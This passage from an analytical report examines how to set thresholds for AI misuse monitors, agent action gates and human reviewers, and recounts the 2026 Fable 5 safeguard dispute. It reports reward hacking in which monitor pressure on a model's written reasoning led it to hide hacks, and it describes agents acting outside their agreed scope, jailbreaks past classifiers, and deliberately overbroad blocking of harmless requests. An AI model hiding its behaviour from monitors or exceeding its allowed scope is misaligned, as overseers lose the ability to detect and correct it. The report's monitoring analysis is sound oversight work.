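| 0.02% | $10 | $500 | $20 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $475 | $20 |
| 98% | $49,000 | $10 | $20 |

Review is cheaper than letting the agent continue once the probability of harm exceeds $20 ÷ $50,000, or 0.04%. Stopping the agent at once is cheaper than review when that probability exceeds 1 − ($20 ÷ $500), or 96%. The company should therefore send every case between 0.04% and 96% to the reviewer. Without a reviewer, it should stop the agent whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 1%.

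The upper threshold depends heavily on how often the reviewer overlooks harmful cases. If the reviewer overlooks one in ten, each review adds an expected cost of $5,000 × the probability of harm. This barely changes the lower threshold, but it reduces the upper one from 96% to 8.7%. A company that overestimates its reviewers' accuracy will send them cases it should have stopped automatically.

In this example, deferral is also never worthwhile if a review costs more than about $495, just under the cost of a wrongful stop. Human review does so poorly in the first table because reading a chat session there costs three times as much as wrongly blocking it. Review makes more sense before a ban or before the company throws away a day of an agent's work.

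*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derives the two thresholds from the ROC curve for decisions with unequal costs. It tests the rule on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, using seven sets of costs and benefits. Deferral was worthwhile only in the three sets with the most costly errors. In the other four, errors cost too little to justify giving up the benefit of an immediate correct decision. Across the three sets where deferral was worthwhile, the share of patients deferred rose from about a sixth to well over half as the cost of errors quadrupled. The rule predicts this increase, but the exact shares mean little because the test set had only about 77 patients.

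*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. A company should therefore check that its monitor's raw scores are calibrated before applying a figure like 96% to them.

Both thresholds should also be easy to change. Qian calls the threshold for escalating a case "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system that can't adjust it when the stakes rise is badly built. Qian also recommends limiting the damage from a miss, for instance with a spending cap. If a cap reduced the worst loss in the example from $50,000 to $5,000, the company could let agents continue up to a probability of 0.4% instead of 0.04%, and would have fewer cases to review.

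### Two settings for a gate

A monitor can avoid late alarms by checking each action before it happens. *ScopeJudge*, the study of agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, tests such gates. If the gate rejects an action, the agent has to propose another or a human has to decide. Five professional security testers labeled 4,897 actions from 100 agent runs and found that 7.7% were outside the scope the client had agreed to. Eight language models judged the same actions with five different amounts of context.

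Converted to 1,000 actions, of which 77 are violations, the results for the study's two recommended settings are:

| | Cost-sensitive setting | High-stakes setting |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| What it sees besides the proposed action and general rules | User's request and the agent's earlier actions | User's request |
| Detection rate | 87% | 94% |
| Precision | 50% | 39% |
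| Violations missed | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| False alarms | 67 | 115 |
| Price | $3.22 | $4.20 |

Opus avoids 5.4 misses but raises about 48 more false alarms, or nine for each miss avoided. Ignoring the small difference in price, a company should choose Opus if it considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. This is likely if a rejected action goes back to the agent, because a false alarm then wastes a few seconds of computing, while a miss could let the agent attack a stranger's server. If every alarm interrupts a human, the choice is less obvious.

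The figure of nine applies only when violations are as common as in the test, where the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to go out of scope. If one action in 1,000 were a violation and both judges kept the same error rates, Opus would raise about 750 extra false alarms for each miss it avoided. A company with well-behaved agents might then prefer GLM-5.2 even though it is just as concerned about misses.

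The gap between the two detection rates is also uncertain, because it comes from about 26 violations and the researchers ran each setting only once. The testers disagreed on 11.9% of the actions, so some of the errors are debatable. Nobody tried to deceive the judges, which matters more for a judge that reads more of the agent's history.

The two settings use different judges that output yes or no, so a company can't move gradually from one to the other as it could with a score. It could run both judges, reject the actions that both flag, and defer to a human when they disagree. This combination, which *ScopeJudge* doesn't test, would apply Chow's idea without needing calibrated probabilities.

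### Thresholds for verified users

Some users have good reasons to ask alarming questions. Suppose biologists' harmless sessions in the running example score 2 on average instead of 0, because they use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. With the threshold at 2.27, the company would wrongly block 39% of them, compared with about 1% of harmless sessions overall. Raising everyone's threshold would help the biologists but let more attackers through.

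The company can instead check who the biologists are and give them their own threshold. Suppose only one in ten million sessions from verified biologists is harmful. With the same cost ratio of 10,000, the best threshold is about 9.4, so high that the monitor would almost never block anyone. If verified biologists had 10,000 sessions a day, the company would miss one harmful session about every three years and avoid about 3,900 wrongful blocks a day. The company could still log the sessions and investigate suspicious accounts.

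This works only if attackers can't easily get verified accounts. If stolen or borrowed accounts raised the rate of harm from verified accounts to one session in 1,000, the best threshold would fall to 0.2, and the monitor would block 96% of verified users' harmless sessions. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because the monitor blocks it less often. The company therefore has to keep watching for stolen accounts after the initial check.

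Verification requires applicants to give up time and privacy, and the company has to pay people to check documents. Students, independent researchers and others without a recognized employer may fail the check through no fault of their own. Suppose verification is as burdensome to an applicant as 50 wrongful blocks. A biologist with five sessions a week would suffer about two wrongful blocks a week without it, so after about six months verification would have saved her more trouble than it caused. A typical user, who has about three wrongful blocks a year, would have to wait more than 16 years. It makes sense to offer verification only to people in the affected professions.

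A company can also use verification to decide who gets a model at all. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access, including the Fairwind Program, among the model's safeguards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026) that Google first opened Argon only to a group of cybersecurity defenders in that program and planned to admit paying users later. This is stricter than any threshold for everyone outside the program, because they can't use the model even for harmless work. But it gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them.

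### Alarms as a training penalty

A developer can also use alarms to train the model, by lowering its reward whenever the monitor flags it. This interrupts no user, but the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

Google has published an example of this. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's safety report on Argon, which covers a training run where the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

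A monitor that relied on the model openly discussing its hacks would therefore have missed at least 11% of them at the start and at least 36% at the end, whatever its threshold. Someone who counted only its alarms might have thought the model was improving. If the true number of hacks did rise by 26%, the number that the model didn't openly discuss roughly quadrupled.

This was a small run that didn't produce a model for release, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning. That model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

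The damage also affects every other response to an alarm. If agents' reasoning no longer mentions the problem, a company can't use that reasoning to decide when to pause or block them, and lowering the threshold won't fix this. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a monitor's verdicts on written reasoning out of the training reward.

Developers can still learn from the alarms. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it observed into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it safer in real use. This is less direct than penalizing each alarm, but a model can still learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The developer therefore needs to keep some incidents out of training and use them to check whether the monitor still works.

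## Allowing for the people who read the alarms

When an alarm goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer applies a threshold too. Some reviewers act on a slight suspicion, while others want near-certainty, and many become harder to convince after a run of false alarms. A company that sets its monitor's threshold without allowing for this may get results far from those it calculated.

### Two thresholds in series

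*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyzed workplaces such as cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then checks the data and decides what to do. The paper treated the monitor and the person as one detection system. It showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the monitor the best detection and false alarm rates on its own, is not the best one for the pair.

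The running example shows why. Suppose only a reviewer can block a session. Flagged sessions wait for the reviewer's decision, and those that nobody reads go ahead. The reviewer's evidence is independent of the monitor's score and has a d′ of 2. The reviewer always uses the best threshold for the alarms that arrive. A miss is still as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, and the total loss leaves out the reviewer's wages.

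| Alarms the reviewers can read | Monitor's threshold | Alarms a day | Harmful sessions stopped (of 10) | Harmless sessions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.27 | 11,700 | 7.5 | 5,600 | 30,800 |
| All | 1.92 | 27,200 | 8.1 | 9,100 | 28,200 |
| 2,400 a day | 2.27 | 11,700 | 1.5 | 1,100 | 85,800 |
| 2,400 a day | 2.82 | 2,400 | 5.7 | 1,700 | 44,900 |

The best threshold for the monitor alone is 2.27. If the company has as many reviewers as it likes, it should lower the threshold to 1.92 and accept more than twice as many alarms, because the reviewers will clear most of the harmless sessions. If the reviewers can read only 2,400 alarms a day, the company should raise the threshold to 2.82. At 2.27 they would read a random fifth of the queue, and most of the harmful sessions would go ahead unread. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first would work as well as raising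 the threshold.

Even at a threshold of 2.82, the small team results in a higher total cost than having no reviewers and letting the monitor block sessions by itself at a threshold of 2.27, which has a total cost of 35,000. The company would do better to block every flagged session immediately and have the team release the harmless ones it finds, which lowers the total cost to about 34,000.

The reviewer's threshold matters just as much. With the monitor at 2.27, only one alarm in about 1,500 is real, but a miss is so bad that the ideal reviewer would still block nearly half of the harmless sessions in the queue. A conscientious reviewer might instead block only sessions that are more likely than not to be harmful, which would stop about one harmful session a month. The company therefore has to tell reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, not just ask them whether a session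 looks harmful.

These are optimistic estimates of how much people add. Sorkin and Woods assumed that the monitor's evidence and the person's are partly correlated, which reduces what the person can add. A reviewer who reads the same transcript as the monitor may be misled by the same cover story. People also make poor use of the monitor's verdict. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received an aid's judgment and its confidence on every trial, and performed poorly even when the aid had a d′ of 3, like the monitor in the running example. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes one proposed explanation, which is that people shift their threshold in the right direction after an alarm, but not far enough.

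### Crying wolf

Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied how a false alarm weakens people's response to the next warning. Volunteers faced the threat of an electric shock and received three successive warnings over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did acted as soon as the first warning began. False alarms affected both the volunteers' fear and their willingness to protect themselves. A reviewer has less at stake than someone waiting for a shock, so fear is unlikely to keep the reviewer attentive.

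Later experiments varied the precision of the alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the precision, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. This is a bad strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At 25% precision, answering a random quarter of the alarms misses three-quarters of the real problems. Such a person should instead answer every alarm if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and none otherwise.

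People respond to alarms very differently if they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm warned of faulty containers while the participants worked on other tasks, and its precision ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could only trust or ignore each alarm. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ended up ignoring more than 90% of them.

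In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. Almost nobody ignored the alarms any more. Even at 10% precision, people checked most of them and made the right decision on about 98% of them, but those with low-precision alarms completed about a fifth less work on their other task than in the first experiment. Making the check take 14 seconds changed little, but the benefit of being able to check depended on how much other work people had.

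So a company can prevent much of the cry-wolf effect by giving reviewers the full transcript and time to read it. It is uncertain how well this works over longer periods or when real alarms are rarer. Manzey and colleagues' participants worked for less than half an hour after training, and even the least reliable alarms they saw were right one time in ten. A reviewer in the running example who reads 78 alarms in a working day will see a real one about every 20 days.

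The effect also appears when lives are at risk. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), hazard warnings that are often false become less effective over time at getting people to act. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False alarms, tornado warnings and tornado casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different false alarm records. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false raised expected deaths from a tornado by 12% to 29%.

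### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system also affects what people do when it is silent. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, acting on an alarm, from reliance, doing nothing as long as there is no alarm. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. For example, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast has no reason to doubt it when it is quiet.

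*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment that tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for a hard-to-read gauge to leave its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. The alarm prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The one prone to misses never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures.

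| Group | Sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Alarm prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

The students with the alarm prone to false alarms did significantly worse than those with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves, and with 35% of its false ones. The alarm prone to misses hurt performance much less. Its users knew they had to watch the gauge, and they accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed.

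False alarms also reduced reliance. Students whose alarm never missed a failure could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent, but they steered worse even then, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

Researchers still disagree about this last result. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, people trusted the system's silence whenever that silence was right at least 86% of the time, however many false alarms they had seen. But they also list several studies that agree with Dixon, including *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, an experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler on Meyer's own distinction.

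The practical lesson depends on whether anybody watches the unflagged cases. Dixon's students could make up for the alarm's misses because they could see the gauge themselves. Nobody reads the 988,000 chatbot sessions a day that the monitor in the running example leaves unflagged, so nobody catches its misses. The experiment is therefore a weak argument for raising the threshold of a misuse classifier. It applies better to an engineer who supervises a coding agent and can see its work, but that engineer may trust the monitor too much. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe over-reliance as a recognized cause of bad outcomes. A monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm gives the engineer little reason to keep checking the agent's work.

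#### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 20 earlier studies of imperfect aids and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Later results fit this estimate only roughly. Both of the unreliable alarms in Dixon's experiment were right 60% of the time, but only the one prone to false alarms left people significantly worse at detecting failures than no alarm. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the two better aids improved people's judgments. They note that ignoring advice becomes more sensible as the advice gets worse, so people's habit of underusing aids does less harm when the aid is poor.

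A company shouldn't judge a misuse monitor by whether it is 70% reliable. Reliability in these studies means the share of all cases the aid gets right. Harm is so rare in the running example that the monitor gets almost 99% of sessions right, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would get 99.999% right. Reviewers experience the monitor through its alarms, and less than 0.1% of those are correct.

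### Alarm fatigue at work

Hospital staff work with low-precision alarms every day. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds. They checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and found that 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between 2009 and mid-2012, and 80 of the patients died. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number is probably higher. The reports don't measure how many patients the alarms saved.

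Security guards have the same difficulty with rare threats. In 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. The alarms worked as designed, but the guards were used to false ones and responded slowly. A better detector would have helped only if it had also raised fewer false alarms.

Reviewing AI agents most closely resembles the work of a security operations center. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite interviews and surveys in which analysts report getting too many alerts, of uneven quality, with too little context to judge them. They attribute alert fatigue to the combination of volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure. They propose an experiment in which analysts would see either a bare label, a raw confidence score, or a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on how bad a miss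 and a false alarm would each be. Running it with real reviewers and real agent transcripts would be valuable, because an agent's run can last hours and the harmful step may look harmless on its own.

Some monitors raise so few alerts that volume isn't a problem. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents raises roughly seven moderate alerts a day, which one person could review in about 35 minutes at five minutes each.

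### How many reviewers the example needs

If a careful reading takes five minutes, reviewing one day's 11,700 alarms at a threshold of 2.27 takes 975 hours. A reviewer who reads for six and a half hours a day gets through 78 alarms, so the company needs 150 reviewers on duty every day, or about 210 employees to cover weekends. At $40 an hour, the reading costs about $14 million a year, or roughly $5,000 for each harmful session in the queue. That is a small amount to spend on a session that could lead to a biological attack, but far too much to spend on spam.

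The 232,000 alarms a day at the best threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000,000 would need nearly 3,000 reviewers on duty.

Most companies would put a second automated filter between the monitor and the reviewers, such as a larger language model that is too expensive to run on every session. Suppose this filter passes on 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | No filter | Filter added | Filter added, first threshold lowered |
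|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor's threshold | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.50 |
| Sessions the filter reads a day | none | 11,700 | 66,800 |
| Alarms for reviewers a day | 11,700 | 590 | 3,350 |
| Hours of review a day | 975 | 49 | 279 |
| Harmful sessions that reach a reviewer (of 10) | 7.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Share of reviewers' alarms that are real | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 400 |

The filter cuts review work by 95%, so eight reviewers can do what took 150. It also adds about 0.8 misses a day, or 280 a year, because it discards a tenth of the harmful sessions that the monitor correctly flagged. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, those misses are as bad as 7,700 wrongful blocks a day. The filter saves about 11,100 readings a day, so it is still worthwhile if reading an alarm is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful block.

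The company can more than recover the lost detections by lowering the first threshold to 1.50. Reviewers then receive more of the harmful sessions than they did without the filter, in less than a third of the time. The best threshold for the first stage depends on what comes after it, which is the same principle Sorkin and Woods applied to people.

If the filter made the same mistakes as the monitor because both were trained on similar examples, it might pass on half of the false alarms instead of 5%, and the reviewers would still have about 490 hours of work a day. The filter also can't catch anything the monitor didn't flag. Only about one in 14,000 of the sessions the filter discards would be a miss, so a random sample of them would rarely contain one, as with unflagged sessions. The company should therefore measure the added misses by running known attacks through both stages.

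Some companies could also show reviewers how serious each alarm is. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey cite earlier research in which people told true alarms from false ones better with three levels of alarm than with a single alarm set to go off easily. They tested a four-level system because they suspected that people might treat the lower two levels alike and the upper two alike, in which case having more levels would add little.

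### Signs that reviewers have stopped reading

A reviewer who dismisses every alarm in the running example is right 99.9% of the time, so neither accuracy nor the number of alarms closed will show that anything is wrong. A manager should look for other signs:

- Reviewers close long transcripts as quickly as short ones, or faster than anyone could read them.
- They dismiss alarms with very high scores as quickly and as often as those just above the threshold.
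- Many decisions come in bursts at the end of a shift.
- Written reasons are identical from case to case, or don't mention anything specific to the session.
- Reviewers almost never open the full record, ask for more information or pass a case to a colleague.
- Two reviewers who receive the same difficult case both dismiss it within seconds.
- Users or other teams report harm in sessions that a reviewer had cleared.
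- Reviewers dismiss harmful cases that the company has planted in the queue.

Some of these have innocent explanations. An experienced reviewer may recognize a common false alarm in ten seconds, and if managers punish speed, reviewers will mostly learn to leave the window open longer. Planted cases are the best check because the company knows the right answer. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

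If each of the 150 reviewers gets one planted case a day, this adds only about 1% to their work. By the rule of three, two days without a miss would show that the team overlooks fewer than about 1% of such cases. Showing that a single reviewer's miss rate is below 10% would take about 30 working days without a miss.

Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. Norman Mackworth found in the 1940s that people who watched a clock hand for rare jumps detected 10% to 15% fewer of them after half an hour. In later versions of the task, adding artificial signals reduced the decline, but only if they resembled the real ones. The company should make planted cases resemble the attacks it fears, and tell reviewers that some alarms are tests but not which ones. If reviewers still miss planted cases, the company should try giving each person fewer alarms before it blames anyone for carelessness.

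## When a company and a government disagree about blocking

US officials thought Claude Fable 5's safeguards were too easy to get around, so in June 2026 the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users were complaining at the time that the same safeguards blocked too much. The table lists the main decisions about blocking from the launch to Fable 5.2.

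| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with broad classifiers | Less than 5% of sessions trigger a safeguard |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model | Nobody can use Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores the model with a new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests go to a weaker model |
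| August 7 | Anthropic revises the biology classifier | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Some users see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | Strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards remain |

### Why Anthropic blocked harmless requests on purpose

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. To release Fable 5 to everyone, the company needed classifiers that blocked access to the model's hacking abilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how it set them. The cybersecurity classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which a defender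 might also make. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The threshold rule explains part of the margin, since a company that considers misses very serious should flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic also wants the margin to protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one kind of request past the classifiers, and if the margin is wide, that request may be harmless.

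This protection can add many false alarms. Suppose attackers in the running example learn a trick that lowers the average score of harmful sessions from 3 to 2. At a threshold of 2.27, the monitor would then catch 39% of them instead of 77%. If the company had lowered the threshold by one standard deviation in advance, the monitor would still catch 77%, but false alarms would rise from 11,700 to about 102,000 a day. Even if every attacker used the trick, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only for a party that considers a miss at least 24,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A party might weigh misses that heavily for attacks on power grids, but not for petty fraud.

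Anthropic's other reason, as in biology, was to release the model sooner. This is a good argument at launch, when the alternative is to release nothing, but it weakens once the company has had time to build a more precise classifier.

Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards would hold. In over 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior), although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. In an external partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results show that jailbreaks were hard to find, but they don't measure what share of real attacks would succeed. Anthropic's main announcements about Fable 5 between June and August give no miss rate, so outsiders had no figure to consult when the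 government questioned the safeguards.

### Limits that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made its answers less useful, without telling the user, when a request concerned the development of advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document, and explained that it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. The researcher Nathan Lambert quotes the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

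Lambert found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent. He objected to the hidden one because he could no longer trust the model in his work building AI models, and he suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead. In *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the practice "shockingly hostile". By June 11 Anthropic had put a classifier on such requests too, and it now told users when the system refused a request or passed it to a weaker model.

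The critics had a good case even if one accepts Anthropic's worry about other developers. A user who knows that an answer came from a weaker model can check it or go elsewhere, rather than risk building on a bad answer for weeks. Hidden false alarms also produce no complaints, so the company loses its easiest way of finding out how often they happen. Secrecy makes it harder for a malicious user to find a wording that gets through, but when nearly all flagged users are honest, that benefit is unlikely to outweigh the damage to their work.

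### The suspension

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without describing the threat. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

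Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller explanation (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem.

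A source close to Anthropic disputes part of this, telling Fox Business that officials presented no details in their first call and that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

A government has good reasons to weigh a miss so heavily. A foreign intelligence service can do much more damage with a hacking tool than an ordinary criminal can. A suspension is reversible, but nobody can take back a vulnerability once an adversary knows about it. On June 12, officials couldn't be sure that the jailbreak Amazon had reported was the worst one. And Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, so the government was taking the company's own warnings seriously.

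Anthropic replied that this miss did almost no harm, because weaker models could do the same things. When it later tested this claim, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

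If this is right, it greatly affects the threshold, because an alarm prevents little harm when a blocked attacker can succeed elsewhere. If nine in ten attackers in the running example could get equally good help from another model, the cost ratio would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and the monitor at its best threshold would flag 49% of harmful sessions instead of 77%. Two parties who consider cyberattacks equally bad could therefore choose very different thresholds if they disagree about what help attackers can get elsewhere.

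Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but they don't show what else an attacker might have reached with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, while officials told Fox Business that it opened the model's full cyber abilities. Outsiders can't easily check the officials' claim. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, and a Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

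Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak were a reason to recall a model, no company could release new models. This is a strong objection to treating a miss as infinitely bad. But Sacks described a less extreme standard, which lets a company keep its model available if it promptly fixes a known jailbreak. So the disagreement was partly about whether Anthropic had been willing to fix the jailbreak, and the public accounts contradict each other on that.

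The suspension is weak evidence of how the government weighs misses against false alarms. The order applied to foreign nationals, and American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign nationals. Officials may also have expected the suspension to last only a few days. The government may have had other motives too. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

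More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Reuters reports that leaders at Nvidia and Adobe were among those asking the government to lift the restrictions. Few of them disputed that a government might sometimes need to stop a release. Amodei himself had called for such a power days earlier (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but he wanted the decision based on third-party assessment, with protection against arbitrary or political use.

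### The classifier that brought the model back

On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Mythos 5 had weaker blocking than Fable 5, so the order of these steps suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the models as about what the classifiers blocked.

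Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier Anthropic had trained to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company doesn't say how many attempts it tested. By the rule of three, supporting the 99% figure would take about 300 varied attempts without a miss. Even those would cover only one technique, and an attacker who learns that it no longer works will try another.

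The new classifier also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. CyberScoop expected the change to make defensive security work harder too. The classifier was trained to recognize a particular kind of request, so it did more than move a threshold. But unlike the improved detectors described earlier, it increased false alarms while reducing one kind of miss.

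By Anthropic's own account, this was a poor trade in terms of harm, since the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says they considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier's main benefit was probably helping to get the model back to its users. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

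A company has reason to set a lower threshold if a government can suspend its model. Suppose the company in the running example believes that one missed session in 1,000 will lead to a suspension like this one, which lasted 18 full days. At 1,000,000 sessions a day, such a suspension blocks 18 million sessions, so each miss adds an expected 18,000 blocked sessions. The company's cost ratio rises from 10,000 to 28,000, its best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.92, and false alarms rise from 11,700 to 27,200 a day.

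This effect is desirable if the company had been ignoring harm to outsiders. But only misses reported to the government lead to a suspension, and those may not be the most dangerous. A company that fears suspension has a reason to block whatever a rival or a journalist is likely to test, even if an attacker would gain little from it. Anthropic's proposal for a common scale of jailbreak severity is meant to address this problem.

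### Looser thresholds or better classifiers

In August Anthropic turned to the biology classifier. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten rules, then used those rules to produce examples for retraining the classifier.

The new rules are another possible cause of the fall in fallbacks, besides a moved boundary and better discrimination. The launch classifier was closer to a detector of biology than of harm, so when it flagged a question about a blood test, it was working as Anthropic had designed it. Much of the 85% fall may come from changing the rules, because distinguishing a blood test from a bioweapon doesn't require a very good classifier.

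Anthropic expected the main gains to be in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Professional research questions still went to a weaker model, so the researchers most affected by the launch filter gained the least unless they could get verified access. By August, though, that fallback was the stronger Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which should make the remaining false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help with biology as Fable 5 can, so the change shouldn't greatly reduce the harm a correct alarm prevents.

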